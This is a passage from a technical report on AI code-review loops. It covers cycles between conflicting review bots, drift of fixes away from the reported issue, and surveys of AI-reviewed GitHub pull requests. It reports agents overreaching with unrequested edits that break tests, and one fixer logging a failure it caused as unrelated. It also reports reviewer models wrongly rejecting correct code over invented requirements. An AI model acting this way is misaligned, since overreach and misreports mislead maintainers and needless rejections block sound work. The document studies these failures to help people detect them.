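Lin and colleagues tried to build a filter instead, by training small language models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged. At the full dataset's rejection rate, this filter would lower R sharply by removing about 72 of every 100 comments, but it would also remove about 23 of the 44 that developers didn't reject. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 76%, while a filter that removed everything would score 72%. These numbers are approximate because the test used only 297 comments, whose rejection rate may have differed from the full dataset's.

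### When reviewers contradict each other

Suppose one review bot requires a function to handle its own errors, and another requires it to pass them on. Whenever the fixer satisfies one bot, the other objects. Each comment the fixer acts on leads to exactly one more, so R is 1 and the exchange won't end by itself, even though only one comment is open at a time. The gemini-cli label loop had the same structure.

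An average can hide a cycle like this. Suppose there are eight comments, of which seven have an R of 0.5 and one belongs to a cycle. The expected numbers of acted-on comments over the first five rounds are 8, 4.5, 2.8, 1.9 and 1.4. The second round is 56% of the first, which suggests that the exchange will end soon. But the ratio between rounds then rises towards 1 as the ordinary comments run out and only the cycle is left. A ratio that rises while the number of comments falls is therefore a reason to look for a cycle.

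A script can easily detect exact reversals by comparing file IDs across a pull request's commits. Git, the version control system that GitHub uses, computes each ID from the file's contents, so a file that returns to an earlier state also returns to its earlier ID. The script would miss a reversal if something else in the file had changed in the meantime, so it helps to compare the disputed lines as well.

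A single reviewer can produce a cycle. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites a study by Peitek and colleagues in which a language model repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. With some prompts, the code alternated between a few versions instead of settling on one.

Reviewers can also prolong an exchange when their requests differ but are not exact opposites. The software security company Contrast Security tested a review loop on a feature that had to confirm a user's password and current email address before changing the address. The reviewers all saw the same problem but disagreed about how to fix it. After three rounds and about half an hour of agent time, the main security flaw remained and there were more findings than at the start. The loop stopped only because it reached its limit on rounds. This was a single experiment by a vendor, so it shows that the problem can occur,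 but not how often.

More rounds won't settle a conflict between two rules. Someone has to decide which rule applies and change the instructions of the bot that enforces the other one. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that an agent fix each finding, dispute it with evidence, or escalate it. If the same objection remains after the last allowed round, the agent should state exactly what is unresolved and pass it to a person.

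Another approach is to settle disagreements before editing the code. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewer and a critic exchange text until they agree on a list of flaws, and the main agent makes changes only after that. This prevents the code from switching back and forth while they argue. But the process ends only when the reviewer finds no flaws on its first pass and the critic agrees immediately. Any discussion leads to another round, even if they conclude that nothing is wrong. The method may therefore require more reviews, even if it reduces bad edits.

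### Estimating R from a timeline

Estimating R starts with dividing a pull request's timeline into rounds, each beginning with a review. If several bots review the same commit, their comments count as one round. Each comment is then marked as acted on, refused, ignored or repeated.

GitHub sometimes records what happened to a review comment. Since August, anyone who resolves a Copilot review comment can give the reason as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). When Anthropic's bot reviews every push, it resolves a thread itself once it finds that the problem is gone. For other bots, a commit that changes the lines in question or a reply describing what the fixer did can indicate the outcome. A repeated comment should be counted again only if it led the fixer to make another change. It helps to tally repeats separately, since a high number suggests that the exchange has stalled.

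The table shows an invented pull request after four rounds. The fixer has pushed its fourth set of changes, but no bot has reviewed them yet.

| Round | Comments posted | Repeats | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

R is the number of acted-on comments that followed earlier fixes, divided by the number of acted-on comments whose fixes a bot has since reviewed. Here that is (6 + 4 + 3) / (8 + 6 + 4), or 13/18, which is about 0.72. The denominator excludes the last three comments because any comments on their fixes haven't been made yet. With eight comments in the first round, the predicted total is about 29. The fixer has acted on 21, so about eight more are likely.

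That prediction is rough because eighteen comments are a small sample. Even if they behaved independently, the typical error in R would be about 0.2. The true rate could easily be 0.5 or 0.9, which would mean a total of 16 or 80. Combining data from 20 similar pull requests would reduce the typical error to less than 0.05.

An exchange that ended without intervention always gives an R below 1, because every acted-on comment is in the denominator but those from the first round are never in the numerator. If a fifth review found nothing to act on, the last three comments would be added to the denominator and R would fall to 13/21, or 0.62. A maintainer who measures only these exchanges will conclude that all loops end, so the sample also has to include pull requests that a person stopped or that reached a limit. For those, the denominator excludes the last round if no review followed it.

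Each estimate applies to a particular set of bots, instructions and models. In Sherman's system, the approval rate fell by about half after he replaced some of its Claude Opus 4.8 models with Opus 5. He doesn't establish whether the reviewer became stricter or the worker got worse, but either could change R. A project should therefore start a new count whenever it changes a model.

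## Checking whether the changes still serve the original issue

If the follow-on rate is below 1, an exchange will probably end, but it may not fix the bug a person reported. An exchange can drift away from that bug through small steps that each seem reasonable. Researchers have tested some of these steps in laboratories, and the rest are inferred from how review bots and fixers work.

### How an exchange leaves its issue behind

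| Step | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the diff but not the issue | Some loops work this way, but the effect on drift is an inference |
| "No open comments" replaces "the bug is fixed" as the goal | Inference |
| Each fix adds code that the next review can criticise | Tests show growth under repeated requests; that growth draws more comments is an inference |
| The fixer acts on a mistaken or irrelevant comment | Tested |
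| The agent rewrites the description to match the new code | Inference |
| Nobody who needed the fix is there to object | Inference |

A reviewer that hasn't read the issue, like the one in Sherman's loop, can judge whether code is sound but not whether anyone needs it. Lin and colleagues found that 1,763 of the 17,500 CodeRabbit comments that developers rejected, or 10%, asked for something beyond the pull request's objective. A fixer that works only from the comments has no basis for rejecting such requests.

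When a fixer works from review comments, the exchange counts as finished once no comments are open, which can happen because the reviewer has lost track of a problem. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested language models on code reviews lasting up to ten rounds and reported that most became less accurate as the rounds went on. One type of error was to stop mentioning a defect that nobody had fixed.

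Repeated requests also make code grow. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), coding agents kept editing code that was already sound when repeatedly asked to. They removed things they had added a few turns earlier, up to 13 per codebase for GPT-5.4. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents extend their own programs in stages, and the code got worse as they went. Better prompts reduced the initial structural problems by up to 62.3% but didn't stop the decline. The requests didn't come from a reviewer reading the latest code in either experiment, so neither shows that growth produces more comments.

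Some evidence suggests that revision alone may do little harm. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, analysed 7,660 successful patches by agents working alone. Code written while revising a fix was unnecessary only slightly more often than code from the first attempt (29% against 25%). Much may depend on what the reviewer asks for.

A case from *Adversarial Review* shows how one question can lead a fix away from the original issue. The issue asked for a new option when writing tables with Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. An agent working alone solved it in 24 lines. When a reviewer and a critic joined in, the reviewer asked what would happen if someone called the reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was out of scope. The main agent then added a reading function and removed an existing setting. According to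 the paper, the issue required neither change. The new patch failed the hidden tests. It was only eight lines longer than the first, so a limit on patch size would probably not have stopped it.

The last two steps make drift harder to notice. If an agent updates the pull request's description as the code changes, the two will agree. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their diffs, but a description can match the diff and still have nothing to do with the issue. In Sherman's loop, the description fell behind the code, which at least left a visible mismatch. The person who reported the bug would notice that it was still there, but may not be following the pull request.

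### Imbue's test of review and repair

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles a review loop on a real project. Imbue has a commercial interest in the subject because it builds AI code review tools, including Vet, one of the two reviewers in the experiment.

The experiment used 175 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark. The tasks came from Ansible, an open-source tool that automates computer administration, and qutebrowser, an open-source web browser. Imbue ran an implementing agent on all 175 tasks but used only subsets of them for the review experiments, so the conclusions about review are based on fewer than 175 tasks.

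In each task, an implementer wrote a patch, a reviewer (Vet or Anthropic's Claude Code Review) commented on it, and a fixer acted on the comments. The three ran in separate sandboxes with no shared conversation, and the fixer couldn't see the tests that would score its work. Imbue ran the tests four times on each patch and kept the lowest score.

The average score didn't change by a statistically significant amount, and in more than 70% of trials the score didn't change at all. Some patches did improve, including an Ansible patch that passed 22 of 23 tests before review and all 23 afterwards with each of the four fixer setups.

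Imbue checked for damage by having Vet review 15 patches that already passed every test. Vet raised issues with eight. Six were requests for more tests, and two concerned possible logic or runtime errors. After the fixer responded, one of the 15 patches was worse. With so few patches, the true rate of damage could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%.

In one regression, Claude Opus had correctly fixed the way qutebrowser reads colours, and Vet reasonably asked for tests. The fixer, the weaker model Claude Sonnet, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which Vet hadn't mentioned, and broke an existing test. Imbue calls this kind of unrequested change overreach. Sonnet logged the test failure as unrelated to its changes. On a repository, CI would probably have reported the failure and started another round.

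In a worse case, Opus had written a patch for Ansible's support of SELinux, a Linux security system, that passed 16 of 17 tests. Claude Code Review found a memory leak, a typo and some unused code. When Sonnet received only a summary of these comments, it dealt with all three in four lines, and the patch still passed 16 tests. When it received the full comments, with the reviewer's detailed reasoning, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the patch passed only 8. All nine tests of the requested change failed, so the eight that passed must have been the project's older tests. A project's own CI has only the older tests and any that the agent adds, so it could have approved a patch that no longer did what the task asked.

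Imbue measured how much the fixers changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks.

| Fixer | Comments it received | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

The results also depended on the fixer's instructions. The original prompt told it to fix the issues in the review. Softer versions let it skip anything it wasn't confident about, which eliminated Sonnet's worst regressions but made little difference to Opus. Softening the prompt is easy to try on a repository, and the result fits Sherman's experience of letting his worker dismiss comments.

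The projects and reviewers were realistic, but each patch went through only one round and nobody could step in. The experiment shows how drift can start, but not whether a second review would have caught the damage or added to it.

### Reviewers that object to correct code

Vet's comments on the correct patches were mostly reasonable requests for tests. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often language models wrongly say that correct code fails its requirement. They used over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether the code did what the task described. The models couldn't run any code. One prompt asked for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

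The table shows the percentage of correct solutions that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks in the study.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |

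The third prompt is the closest to a review bot's job, and every model rejected more correct code with it than with the first. Models often accepted fewer buggy solutions too. On another benchmark, the number GPT-4o accepted fell from 19 to almost none, while its wrong rejections rose from 184 to 451. A team that fears missed bugs might accept that trade if people read the comments, but it is a worse trade when a fixer acts on all of them.

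Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for wrongly rejecting code. Nearly half described a logic error that didn't exist. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task. A bot that changes the code to meet an invented requirement adds code nobody asked for. The models had the full task description, so giving a review bot the original issue won't by itself keep its comments relevant to it.

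The percentages probably don't apply to a current review bot. The models are old, the programs were single functions, and a bot on a repository can often see test results. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to repository work by having models judge whether coding agents' patches solved the issues they were meant to fix. When the models were asked for structured evidence that nobody checked, they caught more defects but also rejected more good patches. When they were given results from the official tests, five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches.

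The value of a review also depends on how good the code was beforehand. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewing model saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code, and it returned a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Fixed | Broken | Correct after review |
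|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

A formula in *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) helps explain the difference. Let q be the share of programs that are correct, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. On average, a revision changes the share of correct programs by (1 − q)α − qβ, so it does harm when q is above α/(α + β).

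When Opus reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it fixed 26 of the 33 wrong ones (α = 0.79) and broke 5 of the 83 correct ones (β = 0.06). At those rates, review improves accuracy if fewer than about 93% of the drafts are correct to begin with. Only 72% were, so review helped. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's drafts, it fixed 30% of the wrong ones (α = 0.30) and broke 12% of the correct ones (β = 0.12), which lowers the break-even point to about 71%. Opus's drafts were already 91% correct, so review broke more of them than it fixed.

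In a loop, each useful round raises q, so later rounds have fewer bugs to fix and more correct code to break. This is a reason for more caution after the first round or two, though α and β may change from round to round. The contest problems were also simpler than repository work in that each was a single file with a complete description. Because the reviewer always had to return a whole program, it may have rewritten more than a bot that only comments.

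### What happens over many revisions

Gao and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise short functions three times. When the model was given current test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision but only 67.3% after the second. Meanwhile, the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%, which means the model broke some programs that it had already gotten right.

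Out-of-date failure reports made this worse. In a follow-up, a larger version of the model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when the report described an earlier, faulty version of the code, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. A fixer on a pull request faces the same risk if it acts on a comment about an old commit, so it should first check whether the comment still applies.

These models were small, and the first test required them to make a change each time, while a fixer bot on a repository can decline to make one. Gao and colleagues then tested agents on 24 real bugs from Python projects and found no statistically significant effects, partly because the agents fixed too few bugs for differences to show.

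In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models a single task, writing a mathematical game based on the Fibonacci numbers, and let them talk for up to 10,000 iterations. One model, the Designer, made suggestions, and the other, the Programmer, wrote C code. Four of the 12 pairs started with a correct program. One pair kept it, and the other three moved away from it after 3, 21 and 69 iterations and never returned. The remaining eight pairs never produced a correct program. In most cases where a pair lost its solution, the Designer started the change by bringing up a related topic.

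The Designer roughly corresponds to a review bot, and it usually started the drift, which fits the Astropy case. But it was instructed to respond with design suggestions, so it had no clear way to say that the work was finished. The task was also vague, the models received no test results, and only the cap on iterations could stop the exchange. Even the successful pair spent 7,655 iterations repeating itself. Staron's *What are you talking about*, a summary by one of the researchers, recommends watching the conversation for repetition and changes of topic during the run. That is sensible advice for a repository, but this experiment is too artificial to indicate how many rounds are safe.

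Two other experiments followed security over repeated revisions. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure samples of C and Java code. GPT-4o revised each one ten times under four kinds of instruction, with no human involvement between revisions. The average number of vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 per sample in the first revision to 6.2 in the last three. The researchers also report a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five revisions. The starting samples had none, so that comparison must begin from a later revision.

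Requests for new features, which are typical of drift, led to 158 vulnerabilities across the experiment, compared with 38 for requests to improve security. Security improved overall in 27% of the revisions made under the security requests. Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three revisions by AI alone before a developer reviews the code. Their experiment had no comparison group with human review, so they couldn't measure how much it would help.

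Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found a similar pattern with three models. For GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 chains of revisions had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. They then tried using a static analyser, a program that checks code without running it, to reject any change that introduced a problem it could detect. As a result, the share of chains that became less secure in ways the analyser couldn't detect rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. Because an analyser looks for known faults, it may miss a revision that deletes a check on user input.

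In both security experiments, each revision built on the previous one, as in a review loop. But the requests followed a plan, whereas a real reviewer responds to the code it has just read. It might catch some of these vulnerabilities or ask for features that create more.

### When extra work is worth having

Review also fixes real defects that would remain if it were turned off. Opus repaired most of GPT-5.5's wrong drafts, although at least one repair only removed formatting that had stopped the scoring program from reading the answer. Some improvements don't affect a test score. In Imbue's experiment, Vet found that a qutebrowser patch never recorded that setup was finished, so the program repeated the setup each time it looked up a version number. The fixer corrected this, but the benchmark's tests didn't cover it.

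Changes that nobody requested can be useful too. Goel and colleagues compared agents' patches with developers' patches for the same issues on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real Python issues. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. The researchers then inserted 1,962 small bugs to check the agents' added tests, which caught 68.1% of them, including 102 that the benchmark's own tests had missed.

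The balance was different on a second benchmark with longer tasks, where 58% of the extra edits were code. Agents produced all these patches without a review bot, so the figures don't show what a review loop would add, but they show why a growing line count isn't enough to diagnose drift. A better check is whether a maintainer would have accepted the extra work as a separate pull request. A regression test for the reported bug doesn't need this check, because it serves the issue directly.

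### Three checks for drift

The most important check is whether the case the person reported now works. A maintainer can turn it into a test, confirm that the test fails on the code from before the pull request, and run it again after every round. The fixer shouldn't be able to edit this test. It also helps to save the issue's original text and compare the code with that instead of the latest description. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), a case study of a change across 189 files, describes a similar method, in which a fresh session of the same agent compared the code with a document frozen before the code was written.

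Saving the last commit that passes lets the maintainer return to it later. Gao and colleagues tried an automatic version of this, which accepted a change only if it passed a set of tests and otherwise kept the last good program. This stopped the model from breaking correct programs, but the model also repaired fewer wrong ones. If no test can reproduce any part of the issue, the best substitute is to ask the reporter to try the new version.

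The second check measures the share of changed lines that can be traced to the issue. A line counts if it fixes the reported problem, or tests or documents that fix. For the code, a script can apply a method from Goel and colleagues, which divides the diff into blocks, undoes one block at a time, and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass without a block, they don't depend on it. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded by this measure. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers examined further, 89% changed how the program behaved.

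A block that fails this check isn't necessarily useless. On average, developers' own patches contained slightly more blocks that the tests didn't need than the agents' patches did. When Goel and colleagues used a stricter measure that also counted useful behaviour outside the tests, the developers' patches did better than the agents'. Automatic deletion is also risky, so a person should decide what to remove. Removing blocks using only the tests an agent could see eliminated about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

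The third check is the distance from a person, meaning the number of automated steps from the last human message to the action it led to. If a person files an issue, the agent's first patch is at distance 1, a review bot's comment on that patch is at distance 2, and the resulting fix is at distance 3. A human comment lowers the distance only for the work that responds to it. None of these studies tested whether distance predicts drift, but distance is easy to count and shows a maintainer which changes are furthest from a human request.

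### A six-line fix that becomes 140 lines

Suppose someone reports that a calendar program's weekly 9:00 reminder has arrived at 10:00 since the clocks went forward. A maintainer writes a test that sends two reminders from the same running program, one for the week before the clock change and one for the week after. A coding agent then fixes the bug in six lines, and a review bot starts commenting.

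| Stage | Review comment | Change | Total lines changed | Lines that serve the issue | Reported case | Distance of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patch | None yet | Use the correct time for each date | 6 | 6 | Passes | 1 |
| Round 1 | Add a test | 20 lines of tests | 26 | 26 | Passes | 3 |
| Round 2 | Handle events with no time zone | 30 lines of fallback code | 56 | 26 | Passes | 5 |
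| Round 3 | Avoid repeated time-zone lookups | A 38-line cache | 94 | 26 | Fails | 7 |
| Round 4 | Make the cache configurable | 46 lines of settings and documentation | 140 | 26 | Fails | 9 |

The comment in round 1 is useful, but the one in round 2 is mistaken. The program's database already requires every event to have a time zone, so the fallback code will never run. The fixer adds it without checking.

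Round 3 brings the bug back. The cache stores each zone's difference from UTC, the worldwide reference time, but that difference changes when the clocks go forward or back. The second reminder uses the value stored before the change and arrives an hour late again. The agent's test from round 1 doesn't catch this because it sends only one reminder, so the cache is always empty when the test runs. CI passes, and after round 4 the review bot has no more comments. The agent has renamed the pull request "Add configurable time-zone cache", which describes most of the code accurately but doesn't mention the late reminders.

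The maintainer's test shows that round 2 was the last working version. The share of lines serving the issue gives an earlier warning, falling from 100% after round 1 to 46% after round 2 and 19% by the end. The maintainer can undo the fallback code, confirm that the reported case still passes, and go back to the 26-line version from round 1. If the lookups really are slow, someone can open a separate issue with measurements.

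By round 4, the bots are nine steps from the only request a person made. If the maintainer had asked for the cache in a comment, adding it would have been at distance 1 but would still have broken the reminder. A short distance shows only that a person asked for the change, so the maintainer still has to run the reported case to check that it works.

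## What surveys of GitHub show about AI on both sides of a pull request

In closed-loop review, an AI product writes a pull request and an AI product reviews it, even if a person reviews it too. Large surveys of public repositories show how common this is, which products are involved and how much they comment. They show much less about how often a comment led to a commit that then received another comment.

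### How the largest survey identified AI's work

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), the largest survey, covers public GitHub events from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Because some agents post from their user's account, the researchers identified agents by text that a product adds to its work, such as a link to the Codex website or a line naming Claude as co-author. For some products, they also accepted an account that only the vendor controls, such as `coderabbitai[bot]`. A branch name beginning with `codex/` was not enough, since anyone can choose one.

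This rule excluded 38% of the 4,563,819 candidates that a looser first pass had found, nearly always because only the branch name matched. That left 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests.

Of the agent-written pull requests, 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one AI review. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (1.6% of all agent-written pull requests). Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review.

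The counts are minimums, because the method misses any product that left no recognisable mark. The percentages are less certain, because the method detects review bots, which usually post from vendor accounts, better than it detects AI authors. If agents wrote all the pull requests that the researchers set aside, and no AI reviewed them, the 8.8% would fall to 5.4%.

Closed-loop review grew quickly during 2025. In the first quarter, the survey found 40 pull requests reviewed by the product that wrote them and 57 reviewed by another product. By the third quarter, the counts were 57,080 and 25,492. Much of this growth came from new products. Codex, which OpenAI released in May, wrote 70% of the pull requests that another product reviewed. The fourth-quarter counts are incomplete, so they can't show whether the growth continued.

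### Which products review which

The table gives Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's counts for each agent with more than 200 AI-reviewed pull requests. Amazon Q is Amazon's coding assistant.

| Author | Reviewed by another product | Reviewed by the same product | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 7,515 | 166,442 | 95.7% |
| Codex | 31,601 | 37,247 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 1,171 | 3,811 | 76.5% |
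| Cursor | 2,309 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Claude Code | 2,042 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Q | 48 | 535 | 91.8% |
| Jules | 478 | 0 | 0.0% |

Copilot's reviews of its own pull requests make up two-thirds of the closed-loop review in the survey, so the total could rise or fall sharply if GitHub changed Copilot's defaults. Among pairs of different products, the most common was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer, with 18,114 pull requests.

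*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), an earlier study, found that agents and their reviewers often come from the same company. It introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 agent-written pull requests that many later studies have used, and examined in detail 7,122 of them from repositories with more than 500 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). GitHub's own review bot made 91.0% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests.

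Li and colleagues worry that an AI reviewer may overlook errors typical of a coding agent from the same company. They didn't test this, and neither did Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, who point out that different products may run on the same model. Adding a reviewer from a second company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent review.

The zero for Cursor is probably wrong. Li and colleagues found that Cursor's bot had reviewed 13.5% of the Cursor-written pull requests in their sample. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified Cursor by a link in the text, so they may have missed reviews that didn't include it.

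### Comment counts and review times

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared how many comments four review bots left on pull requests from their own product and from other products. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's pull requests. Copilot, for example, averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on others. Codex averaged about 0.9 on both.

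For most pull requests, there was little difference between the two groups. The higher averages came mainly from a few pull requests with very many comments. The researchers didn't match the groups by size, language or repository, so they don't conclude that bots are stricter with their own product.

Those heavily commented pull requests are the best place to start looking for loops, since a typical pull request had too few comments for a long exchange. But a high count doesn't prove there was a loop. Thirty comments might come from one review of a huge diff or from fifteen reviews of a small one. The researchers also recorded how many reviews each bot made and when it made the first and last, which would help separate these cases, but their paper analyses only the time of the first review.

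The subject of the comments also varied. CodeRabbit labels many of its comments by type, and 35.0% of those on Claude Code's pull requests suggested refactoring (restructuring code that already works), compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. A larger share of refactoring requests could make fixes more likely to drift from their issues. However, the difference may come from the kind of work people give each agent, and nobody checked whether CodeRabbit's labels were right.

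The first AI review usually came within minutes. The median time was 1.2 minutes when different products wrote and reviewed the pull request, and 4.7 minutes when the same product did both. The gap is probably due to which bots were reviewing, since Google's Gemini Code Assist took a median of half a minute, while Copilot, which did most of the same-product reviews, took 17.7 minutes. The survey also had usable times for only 31.9% of the same-product reviews, compared with 79.2% of the others. A reviewer this fast, paired with an automatic fixer, could finish a first round of review and fixes before a person looks at the pull request.

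In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) examined whether bot comments are related to what happens to a pull request, using 7,416 comments by 29 bots on 4,532 agent-written pull requests. GPT-5.1 scored each comment from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and conciseness, and its scores closely matched people's on a sample of 200.

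Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. The quality scores had almost no relationship with merging time and little with acceptance, where the correlations were −0.09 for relevance and 0.06 for conciseness.

Fatima and colleagues describe comment volume as the main driver of longer merge times, which goes beyond their evidence. The study didn't account for the size of a change, and larger changes attract more comments and take longer to merge. A pull request that stays open longer also has more time to collect comments.

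They also found that average relevance was lower where bots commented more (a correlation of −0.20). That would fit a loop in which useful comments come first and later rounds bring minor ones, but it would also fit a bot that posts many minor comments in a single review. The analysis doesn't account for the order of the comments, so it can't distinguish between the two.

### How much human presence remains

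Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews, so their 248,641 pull requests include an unknown number that people also reviewed. That number could be large, because in Li and colleagues' smaller sample, both a person and a bot reviewed 37.4% of Copilot's pull requests.

Across all five agents in that sample, people alone reviewed 21.8% of the pull requests, and bots reviewed 20.1%, either alone or with a person. The other 58.2% had no recorded review, compared with 75.3% of human-written pull requests in the same repositories. Some people merge their own work, and others may read a change without leaving a review.

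*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) found much more human involvement. It covered 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025, in 2,361 repositories with at least 100 stars. Nearly nine out of ten of these pull requests involved only one person. In 78.9% of all the pull requests, that person both reviewed the code and committed some. In another 9.8%, that person reviewed the code and only the agent committed any.

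The gap between the two studies probably has more to do with their definitions than with their different samples. Li and colleagues looked for a formal review. Raida and Hou also used comments and records of who merged or closed each pull request, so they may have counted people who merged the code without reading it. Raida and Hou recognised an agent's commits by words such as "codex" or "claude", so a commit an agent made under its user's name could count as the user's. None of their five categories covers a pull request with no people involved.

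The safest reading is that an identifiable person was usually responsible for the pull request, but this doesn't show how carefully that person read the code. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida later checked the small projects with more than 30 agent-written pull requests and found that a single reviewer still handled most of the work. She also reported that a second person made little difference to the share merged (80.3%, compared with 81.2% for one person). One person who must check dozens of pull requests has less time for each, so a drifting change is more likely to get through.

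*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. These merges can't be review loops, since no reviewer commented. A project worried about unread code should count its quick merges as well as its long exchanges.

### How AI and human reviewers differ

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following an exchange. It examines 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code, from 300 projects between 2022 and November 2025. An AI reviewer commented on agent-written code in only 928 of these conversations, and in 872 of those the author and reviewer were the same agent.

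That count is probably too low. Zhong and colleagues identified who wrote the code by the account that opened the pull request, so they would have counted an agent working through its user's account as a person. Some of the code they classed as human-written may therefore be the work of agents.

More than 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment. A loop can span many short conversations, so this figure doesn't show that loops are rare. If a fixer responds to a comment by pushing a commit, and the next review comments on a different line, GitHub records a second conversation. An exchange of eight rounds could appear in this study as eight conversations with one comment each.

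In the study, more than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. People made such comments too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agents' code were questions about what a change was for. If a fix for late reminders includes a configurable cache, a person who asks why the fix needs one might stop the drift, while a bot that suggests improvements to the cache continues it.

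Pull request authors also adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. The researchers counted a change as adopted only if the new code resembled the suggestion and the project merged it, so a good suggestion on a rejected pull request counted as not adopted. In a sample of 383 AI suggestions that authors hadn't adopted, 28.7% were incorrect. For another 24.0%, the author chose a different fix.

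The AI suggestions that authors adopted made the code grow slightly more than people's suggestions did, adding an average of 0.22 statements each, compared with 0.11. Each AI suggestion also raised a standard measure of complexity, based on the number of branches in the code, by about 0.1 on average, while people's suggestions left it almost unchanged. At that rate, about ten AI suggestions would add one branch, so the effect on a single pull request is usually small. But authors had already filtered these suggestions, and a fixer that accepts everything might add more.

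Pull requests were more likely to be rejected when an AI commented last in a conversation. Depending on the type of conversation, projects rejected 7.1% to 25.8% of these, compared with 0.9% to 7.8% when a person commented last. Zhong and colleagues recommend that a person give the final response before merging. That is reasonable, but the figures don't show that it would prevent rejections, because people may stop replying to pull requests they already intend to reject.

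### CI failures and the claim about retries

Failed CI runs can also drive a loop, since some fixer bots respond to a failure by pushing another commit. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) retrieved 208,843 CI runs from five coding agents, but analysed only the 61,837 that an agent's pull request had started and that had either passed or failed. Discussions of this problem sometimes give the larger number as the size of the study.

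| Agent | Runs | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | 43,852 | 77.4% |
| Copilot | 14,179 | 93.3% |
| Cursor | 3,031 | 72.4% |
| Codex | 180 | 94.4% |
| Claude Code | 37 | 64.9% |

The figures for Codex and Claude Code rest on very few runs. Passing CI also didn't mean a project would merge the change. Copilot had one of the highest pass rates, but projects merged only 43.0% of its pull requests, the lowest share of the five agents, according to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which used the same collection of pull requests.

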